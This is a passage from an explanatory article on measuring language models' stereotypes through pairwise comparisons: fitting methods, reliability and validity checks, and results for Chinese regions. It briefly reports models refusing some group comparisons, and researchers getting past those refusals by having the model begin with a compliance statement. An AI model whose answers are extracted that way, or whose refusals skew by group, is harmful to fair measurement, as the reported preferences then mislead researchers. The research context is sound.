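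Temperature also affects the unit. A language model chooses between two tokens using a formula of the same form as Bradley–Terry, so halving the temperature doubles every Bradley–Terry distance, provided position has no effect. Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and found that scores at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. This suggests that the items' relative positions on the scale are stable, but doubling every score wouldn't change the correlation, so strength of preference may still have changed. The number of repeats had a larger effect on GPT-4o's scores than temperature did.

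### Groups that always win or lose

Suppose nurses win every comparison. Raising their score from 3 to 4 makes that result slightly more probable, and raising it to 5 makes it more probable still. The likelihood keeps rising with the score, so the best-fitting score is infinite.

Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood for unanimous pairs, arguing that other comparisons constrain the scores. This works if nurses always beat lawyers but sometimes lose to teachers, and fails if nurses never lose to any group. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for this to work, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. However one divides the groups into two sets, each set must have at least one win over the other. A single unbeaten group violates the condition, and so does a set of ten groups that always beat the remaining 88, even if the ten often lose to each other.

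This is a practical risk with SCoUT's list of groups, because a model may never pick criminals as the warmer group. Researchers therefore constrain the scores. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a ridge term, a penalty that grows with the square of each score, to keep scores finite when choice probabilities are near 0 or 1. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a constraint equivalent to giving each item two imaginary comparisons, one won and one lost.

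These restraints make the scores usable, but they also partly determine the scores of the most extreme groups. Tsukida and Gupta describe a simple version that moves half an answer from a unanimous winner to the loser. Ten wins out of ten then count as 9.5, or 95%, which gives a distance of 1.6. A hundred wins out of a hundred count as 99.5%, which gives 2.6. The model chose the same group every time in both cases, so the difference comes only from the number of questions.

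The likelihood that Wu and colleagues give has no term to limit extreme scores, yet their scores are finite, with the coldest group 2.53 standard deviations below the mean. Either every group won some comparisons and lost others, or something in the fitting, perhaps just the point at which the program stopped, limited the extreme scores. The order of the groups in the middle of the scale is reliable in both cases, but the distance between criminals and the other groups may not be.

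### Asking about fewer pairs

A list of n groups has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At ten answers per pair, the 4,753 pairs among 98 groups require 47,530 answers for warmth and another 47,530 for competence. Studies on this scale are feasible. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 calls. Comparing every pair of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* would have required 124,750 comparisons for each of 23 models.

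A scale doesn't need every pair, because groups that never meet can still be linked through others. Teachers connected nurses to lawyers in the example. If each of the 98 groups meets only 20 others, there are 980 pairs, about a fifth of the total. Mazeika and colleagues also choose which pairs to ask about:

1. They start with a random set of pairs in which every item appears equally often, and fit scores to the answers.
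2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose scores are close together and whose items have had few comparisons.
3. They ask the model about a batch of these pairs, fit the scores again, and repeat.

Pairs that are close together on the scale are the most informative. If a model has already placed nurses far above criminals, asking it to compare the two again adds almost no information. Mazeika and colleagues report that this procedure predicts choices better than random sampling does for the same number of questions. By default, they ask the model to compare 2N log₂ N pairs for N items, which is about 9,000 pairs for 500 outcomes, or 7% of the possible pairs. Using many more pairs may add little. When Licht and colleagues doubled the number of pairs for their survey answers about immigration, each of which already had about 38 comparisons, the accuracy and correlation hardly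 changed.

However, choosing pairs adaptively can make a scale look more reliable than it is. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, note that advocates of the method in educational testing have repeatedly claimed very high reliability for it. But in simulations described in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, adaptive pairing could push a standard reliability statistic above 0.8 even when the data were random. Held-out accuracy may instead look too low, because the chosen pairs are close and their winners are hard to predict. Setting aside a random sample of pairs before the adaptive stage avoids the problem.

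### How well SCoUT's scores predict choices

Wu and colleagues tested their scores on held-out pairs. A prediction counts as correct if the model chose the higher-scoring group more than half the time. They tested six models from three families, first with a plain question and then with a reasoning prompt, which asks the model to work through the comparison before it answers. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights.

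| Model | Warmth, plain | Warmth, reasoning | Competence, plain | Competence, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 68.8% | 84.4% | 74.7% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 74.7% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 89.0% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 95.8% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% | 84.8% | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 97.9% |

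The larger model did better than the smaller one in every family, and competence was usually easier to predict than warmth. Reasoning raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points for the two DeepSeek models, but most of the other changes were within the margins of error (about 2 to 6 points) and two were slightly negative, so the benefit is less general than the averages suggest. All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 237 pairs, a twentieth of the total. If the test set was that size, the difference between 97.0% and 97.9% is two pairs.

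High accuracy shows that a single ordering accounts for most of the model's choices, which was far from guaranteed. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can represent a cycle, as when rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. Autenrieth found them in only 0.22% of the triples sampled from GPT-5.1's choices, and the fitted scores matched the direction of 92.79% of its choices.

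Accuracy can be roughly converted into the number of levels a model distinguishes. Suppose a model sorts the 98 groups into equal tiers, always picks the group from the higher tier, and chooses at random within a tier. Its accuracy would be 75% with two tiers, 88% with four, and about 95% with ten. The best results in SCoUT therefore correspond to ten or more distinguishable levels. DeepSeek-7B's 68.8% for warmth is lower than a model would get by consistently dividing the groups into a warm half and a cold half.

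A model can have low accuracy even if its choices are consistent. If it always picks the first option for a certain pair, its choices across the two orders average to exactly 50%. Wu and colleagues' formula counts such a tie as an error whatever the fitted scores are. Part of the gap between small and large models may therefore come from position bias or indifference. They attribute the gains from reasoning to less noisy comparisons, but a model that reasons might just produce fewer ties.

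Accuracy also depends only on which group wins, not by how much. The compromise scores for nurses, teachers and lawyers would get 100% despite being wrong about every share, so interpreting the distances requires comparing predicted with observed shares as well. High accuracy also doesn't show that the scale measures warmth. A model that always picked the group whose name came first in the alphabet would be perfectly predictable, but its "warmth" scores would reflect only alphabetical order.

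Scores that predict a model's choices may not predict its other behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to models' choices between outcomes, and each of the 28 sets of scores predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The study then had the models compete at a task and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Some of these outcomes came from the top third of the model's own ranking and others from the bottom third. The study reports a gap between the fitted preferences and what the models did.

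Wu and colleagues also compared the orderings from different models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. Among the models with around 70 billion weights, given reasoning prompts, the mean correlation was 0.923 for warmth and 0.969 for competence. They take this as evidence of a stereotype structure that doesn't depend on the model. However, these models learned from overlapping text, and the list includes groups such as criminals and doctors that any competent reader would place near the ends of the scales. The models could also agree with each other but all differ from people in the same way. To interpret the scale, Wu and colleagues also sorted the groups into clusters and collected emotion ratings for them.

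### The ceiling on win rates

Some researchers skip the fitting and report each group's win rate, the share of its comparisons in which the language model chooses it. This is a reasonable shortcut if every pair has been compared equally often, because the Bradley–Terry model puts the groups in the same order as their win rates. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Liusie, Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that the two methods performed almost identically when all comparisons were available, but that the Bradley–Terry model was slightly but consistently better with only some of the pairs.

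Win rates are unreliable when some pairs are missing because they depend on which opponents each group was compared with. A group will have a high warmth win rate if it happens to be compared with criminals and drug addicts, and a low one if it is compared with nurses and teachers. Adaptive sampling makes this worse because it matches groups with close scores, which pulls every group's win rate towards 50%.

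Even with complete data, win rates have a ceiling that makes their spread easy to misread. Suppose a model always chooses between n groups according to one fixed order. The lowest group wins none of its n − 1 comparisons, the next wins one, and the highest wins them all. The win rates are therefore 0, 1/(n − 1), 2/(n − 1) and so on up to 1. The standard deviation of these evenly spaced numbers is

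SD = √((n + 1) / (12(n − 1)))

For 34 groups, this standard deviation is √(35/396), or about 0.30, which is the largest that any complete set of comparisons can give. The range is 1.00.

The formula depends only on the number of groups. If a model always picks the group it associates with more warmth, its win rates will be the same whether the gap between the warmest and coldest of the 34 groups is small or large. A standard deviation of 0.30 shows that the model's choices follow a consistent order. It isn't evidence that the stereotypes are strong, and comparing it with the standard deviation of people's ratings on a five-point scale would be meaningless.

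When every choice is unanimous, fitting scores to the answers can't show how far apart the items are. The scores grow without limit unless regularization restrains them, and then the regularization determines the distances. Only pairs on which the model's answers vary contain information about distance. A low temperature removes much of that variation. A reasoning prompt may do so too, in which case it would improve held-out accuracy but make the distances less informative. The model's answer probabilities, where available, can still distinguish a choice made with 99% probability from one made with 99.99%, even though ten repeats would usually be unanimous for both.

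## Checking that the scale is reliable and measures a stereotype

A fitted scale is unreliable if asking the questions again, or asking them slightly differently, would produce different scores. It is invalid if it consistently measures something other than a stereotype about warmth or competence. High accuracy on held-out questions doesn't rule out either problem, because those questions have the same wording and setting as the rest.

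### Repeating the question and swapping the order

To check reliability, a researcher can split the repeated answers in half, fit a scale to each half and correlate the two scales. If the groups in the middle of one scale rank quite differently in the other, there are too few answers to order them. The answers need to be sampled at a temperature above zero, because repeated answers at zero would be the same and the two halves would agree whether or not the scale was reliable.

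The next step is to compare the answers across the two orders, because averaging them hides how much position bias there was. In the table, four models compare nurses with lawyers on warmth.

| What the model does | Nurses chosen when named first | Nurses chosen when named second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
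| Always picks the second option | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses, and the researcher records a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four can look like a model with no preference, and only the separate columns show the position bias. Mazeika and colleagues would still count the second and third models as indifferent, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives some support for this. A model called JEV compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. When JEV gave its chosen option a probability above 95%, swapping the order never changed the winner. When the probability was below 50%, which was presumably possible because JEV could also declare a tie, swapping changed the winner 37% of the time. These least confident choices made up a fifth of the pairs but over four fifths of the changes.

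Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found something similar when twelve models chose between investments. Moving an option within the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, but the order of preference stayed relatively stable except when the model was nearly indifferent between options. The overall rate of changed winners therefore depends on which pairs are in the list. A list with many pairs like criminals and doctors will have a low rate even if the model can't order ordinary occupations consistently, so it makes sense to report the rate for close pairs separately.

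In the worst case, position determines every answer. Each group then wins half its comparisons, and any differences between the scores are due to chance. Standardising stretches those differences to a standard deviation of 1, so the result looks like any other scale. The warning signs are that swapping the order changes nearly every winner and that the fitted scores predict held-out choices no better than chance.

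### Counting cycles

Longer lists have more triples in which a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) can occur, so researchers often report Kendall's coefficient of consistence, which compares the number of cycles with the largest number possible. For an even number of items n, it is

1 − 24d / (n³ − 4n)

where d is the number of cycles. In a complete comparison of 80 texts, *JEV versus LLMs* reports 639 cycles among 82,160 triples. The maximum is 21,320, so the coefficient is 0.97. With SCoUT's 98 groups, a model that chose at random would produce about 38,000 cycles out of a possible 39,200, for a coefficient of about 0.03.

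Cycles are more common in some other tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that models judging long answers to questions had violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. However, the test leaves out triples in which one answer beat both of the others, because those can't form a cycle. This raises the rates, so they aren't comparable with rates over all triples.

The absence of cycles is also a weak requirement, because a model can satisfy it with choices barely above 50%. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a lenient and a strict test of whether a model has a single order. For every pair, the model has to choose in line with the order at least half the time to pass the lenient test, and at least 90% of the time to pass the strict one. A scale that passes only the lenient test gives the direction of the differences but may get their size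 wrong. JEV's choices had this weakness. They met the basic requirement on direction in 98% of ordered triples, but met strong stochastic transitivity, which also constrains the size of the preferences, in only 80%.

Researchers usually treat cycles as noise around one true ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption by having seven open-weight models repeatedly compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They then simulated how many violations of strong transitivity a single noisy ranking would produce. The models produced significantly more in nearly every case, even when the wording and presentation order were fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman,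 but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model switches between several orders, each consistent in itself. This could easily happen with warmth, which covers several traits. Suppose a model judges warmth by friendliness in a third of its answers, by helpfulness in another third and by honesty in the rest, with these rankings:

| Trait | Warmest | Middle | Coldest |
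|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | Comedians | Surgeons | Judges |
| Helpfulness | Surgeons | Judges | Comedians |
| Honesty | Judges | Comedians | Surgeons |

Comedians beat surgeons in two thirds of the answers, surgeons beat judges in two thirds, and judges beat comedians in two thirds. Repeating the comparisons more times won't remove this cycle, so the researcher has to ask about the traits separately.

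Finding several orders doesn't prove that a model has several points of view, though. Chawla and colleagues estimate that OLMo 3 7B used nearly five orders for the populations of American cities, where only one order is correct. In such cases, the extra orders may come from patchy knowledge or some other quirk. Their fitting method was also less accurate on simulated data with five orders than on data with up to four.

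### Refusals and ties

Many models refuse some comparisons between social groups, and the researcher has to decide how to count the refusals. Chawla and colleagues treat each refusal as a coin toss. In their formula, the model picks at random with probability α and otherwise follows its scores. If α is 0.2, no group can win more than 90% of the time.

This works if refusals are unrelated to the answer the model would have given, but they may not be. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models which of two entities a user should donate to. They counted how many attempts it took to get an answer, up to 100. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. The correlation between an entity's rank and the number of refusals ranged from 0.57 to 0.83.

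Refusals could erase a stereotype from the data. Suppose a model would call lawyers warmer than a religious minority in eight answers out of ten, but refuses to give six of those eight. If the researcher drops the refusals, each group is called warmer twice. If the researcher replaces them with coin tosses, each group is called warmer about five times. Either way, the minority is called warmer about 50% of the time, although it would have been 20% without refusals.

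A simple precaution is to count refusals for each group and each likely answer, then refit the scale under different assumptions about the missing answers. Another option is to force a reply. Slama and colleagues got valid answers to over 90% of their questions by having the model begin with a statement of compliance, but these answers may differ from what an ordinary user would see. A forced choice also mixes indifference with position bias, and allowing ties on a sample of the questions helps to separate them.

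### Changing the wording and the setting

A stereotype shouldn't depend on whether the question says "warmer" or "more warm-hearted". Most reliability checks make small wording changes like this. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) also changed the task in which the question appears. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth condition, called neutral, the models saw only the question. The study collected over 1.2 million choices.

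In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "cooler people" and being more democratic. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the models' choices differed between each pair of settings. They kept only the choices that stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped, about 80% of them. They then repeated the experiment on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with paraphrased questions and with different temperatures.

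| What changed | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of tests will show a difference even when there is none. The result for temperature is therefore what chance alone would produce, and the result for wording is not clearly above that level, but the result for setting is. Across all five models, the setting also made a significant difference in 37% of the tests, somewhat more often for subjective traits than for factual ones.

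More capable models weren't more stable across settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with significant differences in 33 of 60 tests, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15. In SCoUT, by contrast, larger models' scales predicted held-out choices better. A model can evidently be very consistent within one setting and still change its answers in another.

The second experiment fitted Thurstone scores to choices among 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or preventing a death. The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The correlation can be high despite these changes because the list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no setting is likely to reverse those. Among the outcomes that involved saving human lives in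 different regions, the correlation between the two least similar settings was only 0.71 on average. SCoUT's list also has extremes, so a high correlation over all 98 groups could hide changes in the order of the religions or the occupations.

The distances between outcomes changed more than their ranks did. Trhlik and colleagues computed how many times larger one outcome's score was than another's, a ratio they call an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55. If settings change the distances between outcomes this much, they may also change the distances between groups, although such ratios are meaningless for standardised warmth scores because their zero is just the average of the list.

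Trhlik and colleagues gave the outcome "no change" a score of zero in every setting to make scores comparable across settings. Standardising each setting separately would have moved the zero point along with the scores. A study of stereotypes could likewise give an entry such as "people in general" a score of zero.

Asking a bare question also affects the ranking. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, all five models ranked countries of the Global South lower when asked a bare question than they did on average across the settings, and higher than average when writing a video script. An earlier audit of ChatGPT's views of places found 97% consistency when it repeated queries in both orders, but it used only bare questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* didn't measure the warmth of social groups, so the size of the effect may differ there. Still, a researcher who has asked only bare questions can't assume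 that the scale applies when a model writes a news article or a job reference.

### Comparing the scores with people's ratings

Once a scale is stable, the researcher must check what it measures. If the question was how society views each group, a valid scale should agree with surveys of people. The model's warmth scores should also follow human warmth ratings more closely than human competence ratings. Psychologists call these two requirements convergent and divergent validity.

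Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, ran this test on words instead of pairwise choices. They asked GPT-3.5 and human participants for the characteristics that Americans associate with various groups, and used a dictionary to score how warm and how competent the words were. These are the correlations between the two sets of scores:

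| | Human warmth | Human competence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 warmth | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 competence | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Each of the model's scores correlates most strongly with the human score for the same trait. If the model's warmth scores had correlated just as strongly with human competence scores, and its competence scores with human warmth scores, both scales would probably have been measuring general approval. As a further check, Nicolas and Caliskan correlated the model's scores with how often people mentioned parts of the body and found no relationship.

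The agreement is modest, however, and it is weaker for warmth than for competence, as it was in Ostrow and Lopez's study of gender and sexual minorities. Part of this difference may come from the human ratings. People agree less about the warmth of groups than about their competence, partly because they see groups similar to themselves as warmer, so there may be no single human rating of warmth for a model to match.

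The human scales also have problems. *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales* (Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 107 datasets with 31,673 participants. The reliability of the scales was good, averaging 0.81 to 0.85 on a measure with a maximum of 1. But people's answers fitted the theory, with one underlying factor behind the warmth questions and another behind the competence questions, in only about 35% of 1,093 cases. In only about 11% of cases, the questions worked similarly enough across groups to allow a fair comparison of average scores.

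Reliable answers can still fail the second test. If people who like a group rate it highly on everything, their answers will agree with each other without separating warmth from competence. A scale fails the third test if a word like "confident" is a compliment to one group and a criticism of another, because a 3.5 for lawyers and a 3.5 for nurses then don't mean the same thing.

A model's scores may have the same faults, and researchers can check for them by fitting a separate scale for each trait word. The scale for "friendly" should resemble the scale for "honest" more than the scale for "skilled". If it doesn't, combining "friendly" and "honest" into one warmth score misrepresents the model.

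### SCoUT's four clusters and their emotions

Wu and colleagues compared their scale with the theory instead of with people's ratings. They plotted the 98 groups by warmth and competence, sorted them into four clusters with k-means, and asked the model to rate how much pity, contempt, envy and admiration each group evokes. The table shows the cluster with the highest average rating for each emotion.

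| Cluster | Example groups | Emotion that peaks there | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Doctors, teachers | Admiration | 3.58 ± 0.65 |
| Cold and competent | CEOs, lawyers | Envy | 2.52 ± 1.02 |
| Warm and less competent | Housekeepers, southerners | Pity | 3.26 ± 0.68 |
| Cold and less competent | Criminals, goths | Contempt | 2.62 ± 0.95 |

All four peaks are where the theory predicts. This is a better result than in StereoMap, where pity was highest for groups low on both dimensions.

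The clusters are weak evidence that there are four kinds of group, because k-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, and Wu and colleagues requested four. Even if the groups were spread evenly over a square, k-means would typically divide it into quarters, which would look just like the theory's four quadrants. To show that there are four kinds of group, a researcher would have to compare the fit of four clusters with that of two, three, five or more. This comparison can fail to give a clear answer. When Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, clustered the words that GPT-3.5 associated with social groups, most measures of fit were best with either 2 clusters or 59.

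The emotion ratings are better evidence. If each emotion were equally likely to peak in any of the four clusters, all four would match the theory only once in 256 tries. But two of the matches are easy to get, because any model that rates some groups more favorably than others will tend to report admiration for the groups it rates high on both dimensions and contempt for those it rates low on both. Envy and pity are the real test, and both would match by chance once in 16 tries.

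An emotion can also peak for a group and still be weak. If the ratings ran from 1 to 5, as they did in StereoMap, the peaks for envy and contempt are below the midpoint. The envy peak shows that the model associates envy more with CEOs and lawyers than with other groups, but not that envy is the main emotion it associates with them.

Another problem is that the same model supplied both the scores and the emotions. It may have learned the theory along with the stereotypes, since the surveys behind SCoUT's list of groups have been in print for about two decades. If so, it could produce the predicted emotions by repeating what psychologists have written. Emotion ratings from people would be more convincing, as would results for groups that aren't in the published surveys. Researchers can also drop the clusters and test whether envy rises with competence and falls with warmth across all the groups,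 so they don't have to choose a number of clusters.

### Whether two dimensions are enough

A warmth score can be accurate and still miss most of what a model associates with a group. Nicolas and Caliskan used 14 dimensions to classify the characteristics that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral gave for social groups. Two belong to warmth (sociability and morality) and two to competence (ability and assertiveness). The others are status, political and religious beliefs, appearance, emotion, health, occupation, deviance, geographic origin, membership of other social groups, and a remainder that includes family and the arts. The 14 dimensions covered 88% to 94% of the characteristics. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral and 63% for Llama 3.

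The models emphasised much the same topics as people, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 across the dimensions. They matched people less closely on whether a group is high or low on a dimension, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.60. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral were more positive than people, perhaps because of their safety training. Nicolas and Caliskan used a version of Llama 3 without chatbot training, and it was about neutral.

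The list counts 14 topics, some of which go together, so it doesn't show that stereotypes have 14 independent dimensions. In the surveys that Fiske and colleagues reviewed, status and competence were almost perfectly correlated, so a separate status score might add little. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the full set of topics predicted how favourably each model rated a group overall. For GPT-3.5, the share of variation explained rose from 24%, when predicting from the general positivity of the words, to 53%. This comparison doesn't show how much the other topics add to warmth and competence.

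Supporters of the two-dimension theory don't claim that it covers everything. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022), who include one of the theory's originators, study the stereotypes that people produce spontaneously and still describe warmth and competence as arguably fundamental. The data on models fit this view, since the four parts of warmth and competence were the four most common topics in all three models. The problems with the human scales don't favour a rival theory either. Friehs and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the rivals' scales would do better. In one earlier study they review, the two factors fitted the ratings of only 1 group out of 25, while four narrower factors fitted 13. In a later study by the same lead researcher, the two factors fitted in all 24 cases.

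Even if two dimensions were enough, ratings of warmth and competence would not measure how much of a stereotype concerns each dimension. Nicolas and Caliskan call this representativeness and distinguish it from a stereotype's direction, such as warm or cold. Americans give nurses and doctors similarly high ratings on both dimensions, but when they describe the two groups freely, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors.

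GPT-3.5's output showed similar distinctions. Its words for men and women did not differ significantly in how warm they were (direction), but more of its words for women concerned warmth (representativeness). Across all the categories, direction explained only about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. A pairwise question measures only direction, so a model could show no bias when asked whether women are warmer than men and still mention warmth more often when writing about women.

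Representativeness also affects how much a score matters. A group's competence score predicted how favourably GPT-3.5 rated the group overall only when competence made up a larger share of what the model associated with it. A forced choice gives every group a warmth score, even groups for which the model would never mention warmth, so it helps to collect free descriptions as well and record how often warmth comes up.

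### Whether the scores predict behaviour

The last check is whether the scores predict anything the model does outside the comparisons. Slama and colleagues had five models compare 72 entities in pairs and, in separate conversations, advise a user on donations. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98.

Some of that agreement probably comes from the format, because the advice also took the form of a choice between two entities. When the models instead divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations fell to between 0.80 and 0.91. The relationship was inconsistent when the task had less to do with judging the entities. When the models answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity, two were slightly more accurate if they ranked that entity highly, and the other three were not.

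*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, used a sponsored competition to test whether models write better for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, and other models judged pairs of entries without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund. Entries written for an outcome the writer ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against entries written for one it ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The results were no better when the fitted scores differed more, or when the models reasoned before writing essays.

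The judges could detect better writing. When the prompt urged the model to do well, its entries won 77% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The content of the outcome could also matter. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

These results apply only partly to stereotypes. Zhou and Ackerman asked whether a preferred outcome motivates a model to work harder, but a belief that nurses are warmer than lawyers isn't an incentive, so there is no reason to expect it to improve an essay. The results are still relevant because fitted scores can predict 94% of held-out choices, as they did here on average, and yet predict nothing about a different task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related mismatch in games. Preferences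 fitted to models' answers predicted their final moves inaccurately, most consistently in how much money the models would end up with.

For stereotypes, the relevant behaviour is how a model describes people or chooses between them, and the link to that behaviour is also uncertain. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs. Bai and colleagues found that associations were linked to decisions when both were in the same prompt, but Abdullah X found no link in separate prompts with detailed profiles. A direct test of a warmth scale would have the model assess people from many of the groups in separate conversations, with identical evidence about each person, and correlate the assessments with the groups' scores. Varying the amount of evidence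 would show whether the scores predict the assessments only when the model has little information about the person.

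## What the measurements have found

Regional origin is convenient for studying stereotypes. A country's regions form a complete list, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which groups to include, and official statistics exist for most regions.

### Ratings of 34 Chinese regions

In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and three Chinese models (Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). They asked each model in Chinese for its "default impression" of the residents of 34 regions, following Beijing's official division of China, which includes self-governed Taiwan. The model rated four warmth traits (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four competence traits (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition) from 1 to 5.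 StereoMap asked how society views a group, but this study did not, so its answers are closer to the model's own assertions.

The models gave clearly different ratings to different regions. Ratings of ambition varied most, by up to three points within a model, and ratings of trustworthiness varied least. These are some of Claude Sonnet 5's averages:

| Region | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
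| Shanghai | 3.25 | 4.33 |
| Shandong | 4.13 | 3.93 |
| Henan | 3.58 | 3.65 |
| Tibet | 3.88 | 2.95 |

In all six models, regions with higher competence ratings tended to have lower warmth ratings, and Shanghai and Tibet both fit this pattern. The correlation ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and only GPT-5.4's was indistinguishable from zero. Di and colleagues call this pattern human-like, but they compared it with the theory and did not survey anyone in China.

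The models agreed with each other more on competence, where the average rank correlation was 0.88, than on warmth, where it was 0.76. The warmth figure combines traits on which agreement differed a lot. The average correlation between two models was 0.79 for friendliness but only 0.51 for trustworthiness. This is partly because the trustworthiness ratings were close together, so a half-point difference could move a region many places in the ranking.

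Competence ratings also rose with a region's gross domestic product (GDP), with an average correlation of 0.81 across the 31 mainland regions. Warmth ratings fell slightly as GDP rose (−0.33). When Di and colleagues repeated the ratings in English, each model's order of regions stayed similar, with correlations of at least 0.75. But GLM-5.2's average competence rating dropped by 0.74 points, so the language of the question can change how high the ratings are.

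### Choices between identical candidates

In the second half of the study, the models chose between two people who differed only in their region. The nine tasks, three each on education, work and social life, included predicting which student would do better at university and choosing a romantic partner. Every pair of regions appeared in both orders, and a region's score was its win rate.

Every task required the model to choose between two people, even if they seemed equally suitable, without the option to answer "no preference". The results show how a model breaks a tie when it has to, but not how often it would have declined to use the region.

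Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest spread in its ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.43. In the choices, its average was 0.28, and Di and colleagues list it among the two models with the strongest regional differences. Both results can hold because Claude may rate regions almost equally yet break every tie the same way, which would push the standard deviation of its win rates towards the ceiling of about 0.30 for 34 regions. GLM-5.2's lower figure of 0.26 may likewise reflect a less consistent ranking rather than less bias.

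Di and colleagues correlated both the ratings and the choices with economic statistics, but not with each other. The scores they published for every region give the following correlations between ratings and choices for two of the models.

| Trait rated | Person chosen | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The likely better undergraduate | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Trustworthiness | The more trustworthy person | 0.33 | −0.12 |
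| Capability | The more trustworthy person | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The intelligence ratings predict the choice of student well. The trustworthiness ratings are poor predictors of whom the models trust, and with 34 regions neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Capability ratings predict these choices much better. The prompt may explain this, since the task was to choose someone to take responsibility for an important matter, which sounds like a job for a capable person. But the prompt also specified that the two candidates had the same ability.

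GLM-5.2's choices sometimes contradicted its ratings. It rated people from Tibet lowest for capability (2.67) and people from Beijing at the maximum of 5. But when it had to recommend a student for an exchange programme, it picked students from Tibet in 97% of their comparisons and students from Beijing in 15% of theirs. It may have been compensating for disadvantage, or reasoning that a student who got the same results with fewer advantages has more potential. The models gave no reasons, so the data can't show whether either explanation is right.

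Some choices may reflect the order of a list and have little to do with stereotypes. Chinese statistics list the regions in a standard order that begins with Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei and ends with Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. When the models chose a partner for a project, the rank correlation between a region's win rate and how early it comes in that list was 0.96 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The correlations with GDP were only 0.43 and 0.46. Position in the list, not wealth, explains why Qwen picked people from Shanxi (4th) in 81% of comparisons, from Guangdong (19th) in 50% and from Hong Kong (32nd) in 9%.

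A model with no other basis for choosing may follow a memorised sequence, like the imaginary model that picked groups alphabetically. An error in recording the answers could produce the same pattern. Either way, these two models' close agreement on this task is poor evidence that they share a belief about who makes a good partner.

### Twenty million comparisons between places

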